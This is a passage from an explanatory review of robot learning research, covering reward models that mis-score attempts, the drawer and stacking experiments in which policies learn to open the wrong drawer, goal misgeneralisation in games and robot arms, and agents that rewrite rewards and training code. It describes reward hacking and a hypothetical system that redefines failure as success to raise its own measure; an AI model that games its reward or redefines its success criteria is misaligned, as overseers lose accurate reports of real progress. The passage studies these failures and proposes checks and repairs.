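General-purpose models make many such errors. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recorded robot attempts, scored from 1 to 5 for progress, and found that none did well across all tasks. They also trained two models specifically to score attempts, and the smaller one ranked first. Real robots succeeded more often when trained with rewards from the larger one, RoboReward-8B, than with rewards from a general robotics model from Google, but they did worse than with human scores.

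Even the wording of the instruction can change the score a reward model gives. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested reward models on the same recorded attempts with differently worded instructions. One model scored the same attempt 1 out of 5 for one version of "pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 for another. The test covered 2,390 attempts and 21,673 paraphrases. Three language models had screened the paraphrases for changes of meaning.

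When the paraphrases described the goal instead of the action, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 gave contradictory verdicts on 30% of attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 61% and RoboReward-8B on 11%. These are worst-case rates, because they count an attempt as contradictory if any paraphrase changes the verdict from failure to success. A single paraphrase reversed GPT-5.1's original verdict about 10% of the time. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, which suggests that training on scored robot attempts matters more than size.

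Accuracy does help. In simulated tests on three tasks, Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation (r = 0.83) between a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts and the performance of policies trained with it. But the drawer experiments show how training can go wrong even after a team has confirmed that the reward model is accurate on recordings.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

In *CriticHack*, a preprint from October 2026, Luo and colleagues trained policies against reward models that looked accurate. They ran most of the training in a physics simulator, so they could measure each outcome from the objects' positions. The reward models had only camera images and the instruction.

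In the drawer task, the arm had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and did not complete the task. In the stacking task, the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube nearby was either blue or almost the same red.

The starting policy in the main drawer experiment had learned only from demonstrations. It opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts, and another 14.1% were wrong-drawer failures. In most of the remaining attempts, it made little progress with any drawer.

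Robometer, the main reward model, received eight frames from each attempt and estimated the probability of success at the last frame. RoboReward-8B scored the same frames on its five-point scale. As a control, the team trained other policies on the true result, measured by how far the simulated middle drawer had opened as a fraction of 54 mm. This control was needed to rule out the possibility that the extra wrong-drawer failures were a side effect of training the arm to pull harder on drawers.

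| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The simulation figures are averages over five training runs with Robometer, five with true completion and three with RoboReward-8B. All runs were tested from the same 512 starting conditions. Training against Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Because the task, starting policy and training method were the same, the difference must come from the reward.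 All five Robometer runs showed the effect, as did three repeat runs on a second computer.

According to Luo and colleagues, the paper that introduced the model, *Robometer* (2026), had already shown that a competitor, RoboReward, gave high scores to attempts on the wrong object and that these scores reinforced the mistake during training. Robometer had the same weakness. Its published training recipe rewards progress and ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. Policies trained this way had a rate of wrong-drawer failures 11.1 points higher than the starting policy.

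The team then tested the simulation-trained policies, without further training, on a real Franka arm with a matching set of drawers. Each condition tested on the arm had 120 trials, split among three training runs for the policies trained with a reward. The wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training against Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. The size of the gap between the last two rates is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, but each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three completion policies.

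### Why both usual checks passed

Robometer passed the two checks teams usually run on a reward model. Before trusting the model, they check that it can distinguish successes from failures, and during training they check that the success rate rises.

A common measure for the first check is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer reached 0.85. But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts that mostly achieved little, and against those the figure was 0.914. Against the 72 wrong-drawer failures it was only 0.539. The overall result is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

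0.83 × 0.914 + 0.17 × 0.539 ≈ 0.85

The easy cases hid the hard ones.

Luo and colleagues found the source of the error by rescoring the same recordings with different instructions. The scores fell almost to zero with "pick up the cup", so Robometer was sensitive to the general task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer scored higher than before and still outscored those that opened the top one. The model could recognise drawer-opening but couldn't reliably connect the words to a particular drawer. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake, although its training data included recordings of successful attempts relabelled with instructions that the robot had not carried out.

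The second check passed because the success rate did rise. In another drawer experiment, the team compared each attempt before and after Robometer training. Among attempts that had previously failed without opening the wrong drawer far enough to count, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. The success rate alone would not have shown the second change, because those 189 attempts were failures both before and after training.

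### Which outcomes become more common

A formula explains why both outcomes grew. It describes training that tries to raise the reward while keeping the policy close to its starting point, by maximising

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy's mix of attempts differs from that of π₀, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The smaller β is, the stronger the optimisation.

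At the best mix, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another cannot improve the total. This requires r(τ) − β · log(π(τ) / π₀(τ)) to have the same value for every possible attempt τ. Solving for the new probability gives

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ) / β)

This has the same form as the target that Wang and colleagues set for their fleet, but applies to whole attempts. It multiplies the weight of each attempt by exp(r/β) and rescales the weights to add up to 1, so an outcome becomes more common if its multiplier is above average. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts.

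A wrong-drawer failure therefore doesn't have to outscore a success. It only has to beat the average attempt, and most attempts by a weak policy score badly. Robometer gave the starting policy's successes an average of 0.64 and its wrong-drawer failures 0.61, against 0.32 for all attempts together. The other failures must then have averaged about 0.18. With β set to 0.5 for illustration, the calculation is:

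| Outcome | Share before | Reward | exp(r / 0.5) | Share × multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | about 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | about 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | about 47% |

This is a simplification, because it gives every attempt with the same outcome the same score, and the value of β is only an example. Luo and colleagues used the individual scores and chose β to match the increase in reward that training had produced. They calculated a rise of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures. Across all eight Robometer runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula correctly predicts that both will rise but underestimates the increase in wrong-drawer failures, probably because it can only reweight what the starting policy already does, while real training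 also creates new behaviour.

The formula fits better when the policy has fewer options. When the network was frozen and training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 across 26 settings. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 training runs in this version of the experiment.

Stronger optimisation can also reduce success. The team had a second starting policy, on a different drawer layout, that had already trained against learned rewards. Robometer gave this policy's wrong-drawer failures a higher average score than its successes, 0.70 against 0.63. Under the same simplification, with β = 0.5, success would rise from 23% to about 36% and wrong-drawer failures from 17% to about 30%. With stronger optimisation, at β = 0.02, almost all attempts would be wrong-drawer failures and success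 would fall to about 4%. In one of the runs with 24 noise sequences, successes similarly fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

The effect also depends on how skilled the starting policy is. If a policy already succeeded in 90% of attempts, with the rest split equally between wrong-drawer and other failures, and Robometer's scores stayed at 0.64 for success, 0.61 for the wrong drawer and 0.18 for other failures, the average score would be about 0.616. That is slightly above the wrong-drawer score, so weak optimisation would make that mistake a little rarer. The drawer policies were far less skilled than this, so their results may overstate the danger for a robot that is already competent. But if the reward model scores the wrong drawer above the right one, the problem remains however skilled the starting policy is.

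### Predicting the result of the stacking task

The stacking task provided a prediction, which is more convincing than an explanation that fits after the fact. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half with the red target cube and half with the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by position, whatever its colour. Stacking the decoy therefore replaced stacking the target, so the relevant comparison was between the scores of those two outcomes rather than between the decoy's score and the average.

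When the decoy was nearly red, Robometer tended to score stacks higher if they used the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube that was. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that the policy would stack the wrong cube more often if the decoy was in that position. They predicted no increase if the cubes swapped places, or if the policy trained with both the nearly red and the blue decoys.

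All three predictions were correct. In the arrangement expected to go wrong, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. In each of the other two it fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 88% and 84%. Training on the true result eliminated wrong-object stacks in all three arrangements. This is strong evidence for the explanation, although the demonstrations used the wrong cube half the time, so the policy had unusually extensive practice at this mistake before further training could amplify it.

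### Checking and repairing a reward

The same rule gives a check that a team can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on a set of test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the attempts they could replace.

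In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other attempt, while in the stacking task a wrong-object stack mainly replaced a correct one. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Its prediction was correct in all nine experiments where the team applied it, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. Outside a simulator, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos. On recordings of the starting policy on the real arm, Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have rejected Robometer there too.

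The evidence covers only two tasks and comes from one team. The check requires someone to think of the bad outcome in advance. A team that labelled only cases where the robot opened the wrong drawer would miss a policy that opened the right drawer but crushed what was inside. The check also cannot detect a failure that the starting policy never produces.

When a reward fails the check, training more gently only slows the damage. Luo and colleagues tried the more obvious fix of giving no reward if the arm moved any object that the instruction didn't name. This backfired in the drawer task. The starting policy also nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre in 85 of its 88 successes, so the rule withheld the reward for nearly every success. After training, successes fell to 25 out of 512 attempts.

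The repair that worked changes the images Robometer scores instead. After each attempt, the simulator puts the unnamed objects back where they started, leaves the robot and the named objects where they ended up, and renders the frames again. If the arm wrongly opened the upper drawer, the edited frames show that drawer in its original position, so the arm gets very little reward. On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score for wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19 and barely changed the average for successes, which went from 0.64 to 0.61.

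Policies trained on this reward did about as well as those trained on true completion. In simulation, drawer success rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, again within the margin of error. On the real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong-object stacks to 69%, the repaired reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames a second time without moving the objects back did not help, which confirms that the improvement came from the reset.

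The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can return objects to their earlier positions. A robot learning in a real kitchen cannot as easily put the upper drawer back for a second photograph. The repair also corrects only rewards earned by moving the wrong object, so it would not fix a reward model that classified a task as complete too early.

The robot did not alter its reward in any of these experiments, so locking the reward code against edits would not have prevented the failures. Passing the check before training does not guarantee that the reward will keep working, because the result applies to the policy that produced the attempts. If a robot keeps learning at work, each update changes its behaviour, and a later version may make a mistake that the reward has never been used to score.

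## When a correctly rewarded robot pursues the wrong goal in new surroundings

A robot can learn the wrong goal even when its reward scores every attempt correctly, because the reward scores only the situations that occur in training. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The arm that learned to reach for red handles instead of the middle drawer was an imagined example, but researchers have produced real ones in video games, in simulated robot arms and on a physical arm.

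### Several goals with the same reward

Suppose an arm learns to take a named object from a table, and during training that object always lies on the left. The reward is 1 for taking the target and 0 for anything else, and it is never wrong. Two different policies could come out of this training:

| Situation | Policy that takes the target | Policy that takes what is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Training: target on the left, another object on the right | Takes the target, reward 1 | Takes the target, reward 1 |
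| New: target on the right, another object on the left | Takes the target | Takes the other object |
| New: target on the right, nothing on the left | Takes the target | Reaches into empty space |

In training, both policies produce the same movements and receive the same rewards. More practice of the same kind can make either one more reliable, but it gives the training code no basis for selecting one over the other.

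The policy a robot learns depends partly on its random starting weights and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning system to pick up some patterns more readily than others. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect training to favour stand-ins that are easier to detect than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. A robot may learn an object's position on the table more easily than its appearance, and the starting policy in *CriticHack* mostly chose its cube by position.

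### The first experiments

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this, using simple video games. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The training levels varied, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The team then tested the trained policy on levels with the coin in a random place. The character still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

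In another game, the policy learned to steer a mouse through a maze to a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, and the mouse went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The policy had generalised by colour, although the training reward fit shape equally well. A third game gave points for opening chests, which required keys. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the team reversed the ratio, the policy detoured to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

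In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found a case in a system that other researchers had built for a different purpose. A simulated agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When paired with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

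The same agent failed differently when the team turned its view upside down, getting stuck near the top of the map. This was incompetence, and it did little damage because an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1. When the agent followed the wrong partner, it received repeated penalties because it could still navigate well.

### What it means for a policy to have a goal

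To say that a policy has a goal is to summarise its behaviour, which keeps tracking one feature of a scene when testers vary the features separately. Nobody can read the goal off the network's weights. Shah and colleagues count a policy's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the policy performs that task well without further tuning. Several goals can fit the same behaviour, and the definition doesn't require the network to have a desire or to represent the goal internally.

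Their definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires that the policy be capable of the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning. Otherwise, its failure may be due to a lack of skill.

Further tests can narrow down which goal a robot has learned. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the wall" both explain why the character missed the coin, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The character reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which favours "go right". The value function gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Another test might distinguish between more specific versions of "go right".

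The team also tried a formal test for goal-directed behaviour in a small grid world. The test compared two explanations of a recorded path: the policy was heading for a particular square, or it had no goal and a fixed response at each position. The probability of goal-directed behaviour was 99.99% for a policy that went to the goal's old location, and about 7% for one that moved randomly once it left a memorised route. The test requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each, which is hard to draw up outside a toy world.

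### Whether the reward becomes the aim

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner disputed the natural assumption that a robot trained to earn reward will end up pursuing reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. An example of reward without the task is getting the reward for eating pizza without eating any. For the arm, it would be pressing the key that records a success while leaving the target on the table.

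Turner's argument rests on the fact that policy-gradient training uses the reward only to adjust the weights. If the arm has always earned its reward by taking the object, the updates have strengthened its tendency to take it, and the trained policy need not represent reward at all.

Shah and colleagues' partner-following agent fits this account. It kept following its partner even though its inputs included its past reward, which showed that it was losing points. Reward hacking is also compatible with this account, because training can reinforce opening the wrong drawer without making the policy seek a high score for its own sake.

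The main reply is that the essay's argument covers only some reinforcement learning methods. A later note on the essay limits it to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, in which the policy does not plan by predicting the results of its actions. A robot that does plan may compare several actions and choose the one with the highest predicted reward, so it makes sense to call reward its target. A question on the forum LessWrong, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports an objection by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

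The arm could still learn the goal "do whatever gets recorded as a success". That goal would earn full reward in the training row of the table, just as the other two do, so the reward cannot rule it out. The arm seems unlikely to learn it, since its cameras show a tabletop and nothing about how anyone scores the attempt. We could be less confident of this with a system that had more information about its own training.

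### Robot models that fumble

Most of the recent evidence on robots comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Many vision-language-action models succeed in over 90% of attempts on it. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by amounts too small to notice, so a policy can score well by repeating what it has memorised. Most of these models learned from demonstrations instead of rewards, but correct demonstrations, like correct rewards, can fit several goals.

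Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for four of them.

| Model | Original tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 36.7% | 80.1% | 76.5% |
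| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 70.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 34.3% |

RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with extra reinforcement learning, with a reward based on success or failure. The two models' rows are almost identical, so the extra training brought no visible gain in robustness.

A large fall in a robot's success rate does not by itself show that it is pursuing the wrong goal. In the examples that Fei and colleagues examined, the arm failed through lack of skill, misjudging where the target was when the camera was moved and going off course when it started from a new pose.

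Newer models fumble much less. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% average success on the LIBERO-Plus tests, including 96.2% when the arm starts in a different pose, although changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult. The model also scored 91.2% on reworded instructions. That score is weak evidence that the policy follows instructions, because the rewordings leave the task unchanged, and a policy that recognised the task from the picture and ignored the words could pass.

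### Robot models that do the wrong task well

Fei and colleagues tested whether the OpenVLA-OFT policy uses its instructions by leaving them blank. Its success rate barely changed on tasks that involved picking out an object but fell substantially on longer tasks, so the policy did use the instructions in some settings.

The team then named a different object in the same scene. Success at the new task dropped almost to zero, and in nearly all the recorded attempts the arm carried out the old task. It put the alphabet soup in the basket when told to put the butter there, and fetched the butter when told to fetch the tomato sauce. The arm was competently pursuing the wrong goal, since it located, grasped and delivered an object. It is less certain that this behaviour meets Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, because the policies were poor at reaching objects in unfamiliar positions and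 might have failed at the new task even if they had attempted it.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained the vision-language-action model π0 to perform two tasks with a real robot arm, each recorded from its own camera position. During training, either the instruction or the viewpoint was enough to identify the task. When the team gave the second task's instruction with the first task's viewpoint, the arm tended to perform the first task and succeeded at the requested one only 20% of the time. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a policy relies on a feature that happened to accompany the right action in training but has no bearing on the task.

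The same thing can happen with large public datasets, which combine recordings from many laboratories. In a simulator that imitates the original laboratory scenes, Xing and colleagues asked three policies trained on one such dataset to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different laboratory's recordings.

Some results are harder to classify. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou and colleagues moved the target, and the arm reached for the place where the target had been. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm grasped the air where the bottle usually stood, and when they put a can of soup there, it took the soup. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when the target had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and the newer π0.5 never succeeded beyond about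 0.4.

These movements fit the goal "take what is in that place", but they also fit a memorised motion with no goal. The policies did rely on their cameras, since Fei and colleagues found that success fell almost to zero when every camera image was black. A better test would be to push the arm off course on its way to the empty spot. If it corrected its path and still arrived there, that would be stronger evidence of a goal. The examples also come without counts, so they show that this behaviour can happen but not how often it does.

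### Breaking the link in the training data

If the wrong goal comes from two features that always appear together, the obvious remedy is to separate them in training. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. The maze game needed more variation, because when Langosco and colleagues placed the mouse's target at random within one corner of the maze, the policy kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

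Xing and colleagues work out why some kinds of variety help more than others. They treat the training data as two equally large sets, each with its own objects and camera viewpoints. If the sets have nothing in common, the strength of the link between object u and viewpoint v is

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

Ī is the normalised mutual information, which runs from 0, when the viewpoint reveals nothing about the object, to 1, when each determines the other. C is the total variety of objects and viewpoints within both sets, measured in bits, where a single option counts as 0, two equally common options as 1, and four as 2. With one object and one viewpoint in each set, C is 0 and Ī is 1. With four of each, C is 8 and Ī is one third. As long as the sets stay separate, more variety within them lowers Ī but never brings it to 0.

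Giving the sets something in common is more efficient. Xing and colleagues recorded a third object from both viewpoints. If all the combinations are equally common, this alone lowers Ī from 1 to 0.4. On the real arm, success in the mismatched test rose from 20% to 75%, and the team no longer saw the arm perform the wrong task. The new recordings never showed the second task from the first viewpoint, so the policy had learned to rely on the instruction even in a combination it had not seen. Adding computer-generated images of each task from the other viewpoint instead raised success to 55%.

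Variety can also make the problem worse. Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints in a simulated experiment from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. The extra viewpoints created new shortcuts, and one model's success in the mismatched tests fell to zero.

### Why no remedy covers every case

Varied training mostly helps a robot handle the features that the training varied. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds, instructions, image noise and surrounding objects. Its success rate with moved cameras was 92.8%, compared with 55.6% for a similar model without this training. The recordings did not vary starting poses, and its success rate from new ones was only 30.3%, compared with 21.7% for the other model.

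Testing has the same limit. A team can list the features that accompanied the target in training, separate each from the target in turn, and record whether the robot follows the feature or the target. For 20 features with two settings each, this takes about 20 tests, but testing every combination would take more than a million. Combined changes can lower performance further than single ones. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 57% of the time with a moved camera, 39% with a new starting pose and 19% with both.

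The hardest features of a training environment to list are those that have never changed. Shah and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that might learn to book restaurants when the intended goal was to arrange meetings wherever its user preferred. Similarly, a warehouse robot might have trained only around adults, and nobody may notice that its training included no children until a child enters the warehouse.

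One alternative is to train several policies and ask a person whenever the policies disagree. This could catch cases that nobody listed, but Shah and colleagues warn that requiring agreement may make the system too cautious to be useful. The method also fails if all the policies learn the same shortcut. Another alternative is to let the system keep learning in the new surroundings without rewards. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up to the original experiment, reports that an agent trained this way went for the coin, but it needed access to levels in which the coin had moved.

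Improving a robot's general skill does not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a learned model of its surroundings and a learned estimate of reward. Better predictions would reduce the policy's clumsy failures, but if its reward estimate is biased, they would also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

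A robot that keeps learning can create the unfamiliar surroundings itself. Shah and colleagues trained a simulated agent that earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping always earned it more reward. Once skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees in most of its simulated worlds and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. In versions where a cleared world could not regrow, the agent still cut down every tree, and further learning could not restore the reward.

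## Systems that revise their own practice, rewards and training code

In most experiments so far, people chose the tasks, supplied the reward and maintained the training code. Some robotics laboratories now hand part of this work to software, usually a language-model agent. In such an agent, a language model repeatedly reads results, writes text or code, and runs the code. This program is separate from the policy that moves the robot, and people decide which files and settings the agent can change.

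### Choosing what to practise

Robot training usually restores the scene after every attempt, which takes a person's time. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, describe a system called FIND that avoids most of this work. A Franka arm practises with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. Its eight tasks form four pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing the drawer. FIND leaves the objects where the last attempt put them and looks for a task that can start from there. Each round has four steps:

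1. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, examines an image of the workspace to work out which of the eight tasks are possible.
2. The software picks one of those tasks at random, favouring tasks with low recent success.
3. The arm attempts the task.
4. GPT-5.6 Terra compares images from before and after the attempt and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure.

The result goes to two places. It serves as the reward for reinforcement learning, and it enters the task's record, which affects what the arm practises next. The weight of task i in the random choice is

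w(i) = max(ε, 1 − p(i))

Here p(i) is the success rate over the task's last 20 attempts, and ε is a small minimum weight that keeps mastered tasks in the selection. Suppose the arm could take a cube out of the bowl (70% recent success), open the drawer (90%) or hang up the mug (40%). The weights would be 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, so FIND would choose the mug 60% of the time and the drawer 10%.

Practice changes only a small part of the policy. The large vision-language-action model, π0.5, is trained on 50 demonstrations of each task and then frozen. A small added network learns limited corrections to the movements that model chooses, and the robot uses a correction only if a value estimate predicts a large enough benefit.

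Over five training runs, average success on the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9% in separate tests judged by people. The final figure is based on 800 attempts. In one six-hour run, the arm made 456 attempts, and a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times, mostly because an object had fallen into an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. When Fang and colleagues removed the weighting by recent success, the policy improved much more slowly.

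Nobody labelled successes during practice, so the result depends on how well the vision-language model judged them. It judged all 100 image pairs correctly in a separate test, but its true error rate could still be up to about 3%. The final success rates are more reassuring, since the model put success at 70.4% and people put it at 71.9%. If the policy had learned to fool the model on a large scale, the model's figure should have been clearly higher than people's. The two figures come from different attempts, though, so a small amount of reward hacking could have gone undetected.

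### Whether choosing tasks is choosing goals

FIND chooses the arm's next task, such as hanging up the mug, without being told by a person. But people wrote the eight task instructions, the rules for when each task is possible and the weighting formula, and the software cannot add a ninth task. Fang and colleagues fixed the list to keep practice within what the pretrained model could already attempt.

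FIND also does not revise its improver in Han and colleagues' sense, because they distinguish the tasks a system selects from the rule it uses to select them. FIND's task probabilities change after every attempt only because the same rule receives new results. If the system replaced 1 − p(i) with, say, a measure of how fast success was rising, and used that formula in later training, that would be process revision.

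A fixed rule can still lead to practice that nobody intended. The weight 1 − p(i) is equally high for a task the arm cannot do yet and a task it can never do. If the drawer jammed but still looked normal to the camera, its success rate would fall to zero and its weight would rise to the maximum. The arm would then pull at the jammed drawer more often than it attempted any easier task.

Fang and colleagues propose that later versions discover their own practice opportunities instead of choosing from a list. That would be much closer to choosing goals, because the software would have to write the instruction for each new task and define what counts as completing it.

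### One cycle of reward rewriting

Writing a reward by hand usually takes many rounds of trial and error. A language model took over this work in Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, an early and influential example. People supply the simulator's source code without its reward, a short description of the task, and a fitness function F, which scores a finished policy. In many of the tasks, F simply measures whether the policy succeeded. One cycle runs as follows:

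1. GPT-4 reads the code and the task description and writes 16 reward programs.
2. The training code trains a separate policy with each program that runs.
3. F scores the resulting policies.
4. The software selects the program whose policy scored highest. It then writes a report on how F and each term of that reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 receives the selected program and the report, and writes 16 revised programs.

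The report matters because F can show that a policy failed but not which part of the reward was at fault. Ma and colleagues ran five cycles in each search and ran the search five times from scratch, so each task involved up to 400 reward programs.

One of their examples concerns a simulated robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. An early program added a rotation term to the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip. As printed, that program paid more when the fingers were further away. A revised version was

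reward = 0.5 · rotation + 0.3 · exp(−10d) − 0.2 · spin penalty

where d is that distance. The term exp(−10d) is largest when a finger touches the object, so the revision reversed the mistake. GPT-4 also made the rotation term stricter and added the spin penalty.

The spin penalty is also flawed, because it barely penalises fast spinning. It is zero up to a rotation speed of 0.5, and above that it equals exp(−5(v − 0.5)), where v is the speed. The penalty is therefore about 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.007 at 1.5. The cycle keeps any program whose policy scores well on F, without checking whether each term does what its name suggests.

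Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Both comparisons use F, which also selected the winning programs. They are good evidence that the search found rewards that raise F, but they don't show whether F left out something the designers wanted.

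Eureka meets Han and colleagues' definition of process revision because each revised reward governs how later policies learn. GPT-4 and the search procedure stay the same.

### How a revision can redefine failure as success

Eureka can rewrite the reward but not F, the fitness function that measures success at the task. This separation prevents it from mistaking a higher reward for better performance. Suppose a reward gives 1 for an open drawer, and the policy trained on it opens the drawer in 20% of attempts. Because most attempts score 0, a language model rewrites the reward to give 1 for gripping the handle. The next policy grips the handle in 95% of attempts but opens the drawer in only 5%.

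| | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| What earns 1 point | Opening the drawer | Gripping the handle |
| Average reward under its own rule | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Drawer opened | 20% | 5% |

The second policy looks far better than the first when each is measured by its own reward, because attempts that used to count as failures now count as successes. Han and colleagues warn that a system can improve by its own measure in this way without any physical progress. If F measured how often the drawer opened, Eureka would discard the revision. A system that could also rewrite F, or that had no F, might keep it. The revision need not be an attempt to cheat, since rewarding a grip is a reasonable way to help a policy that rarely succeeds.

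Keeping F fixed only helps with what F measures. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the method to policies meant for real robots. They found that a search guided by F tends to favour rewards without safety terms, such as a penalty for high motor torque, because a simulated robot can often score higher by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally. Adding the penalties by hand afterwards can make the robot too cautious if they outweigh the task reward.

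DrEureka tells the language model to include terms for stable, smooth movement when it writes the reward. This makes safer programs more likely, but the selection step still compares only the task scores, so a program that followed the instruction poorly could be selected if its policy scored well enough.

DrEureka also revises another part of the improver, the simulator's physics. Its software changes one physical property at a time, such as friction, and records the range over which an initial policy still works. The language model then chooses which properties to vary during training and how widely. Each set of choices produces a policy trained under different conditions. This makes the policies' simulation scores hard to compare, so the team tested them all on real robots.

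A four-legged Unitree Go1 walked 34% faster and 20% further with the resulting policies than with policies trained using a human-designed reward and settings. On a robot hand, the best policy turned a cube nearly four times as much in the same time as the human-designed one. Another policy kept the four-legged robot balanced on a yoga ball for minutes at a time. These tests came after the rewriting had finished, so a failure on the real robot could not lead to a better reward.

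### Agents that edit training code on real robots

Researchers at Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley moved the revision cycle onto physical robots (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, *ENPIRE*, 2026). They gave the work to coding agents, which are language-model agents that write and run software. They compared OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code running Kimi K2.6.

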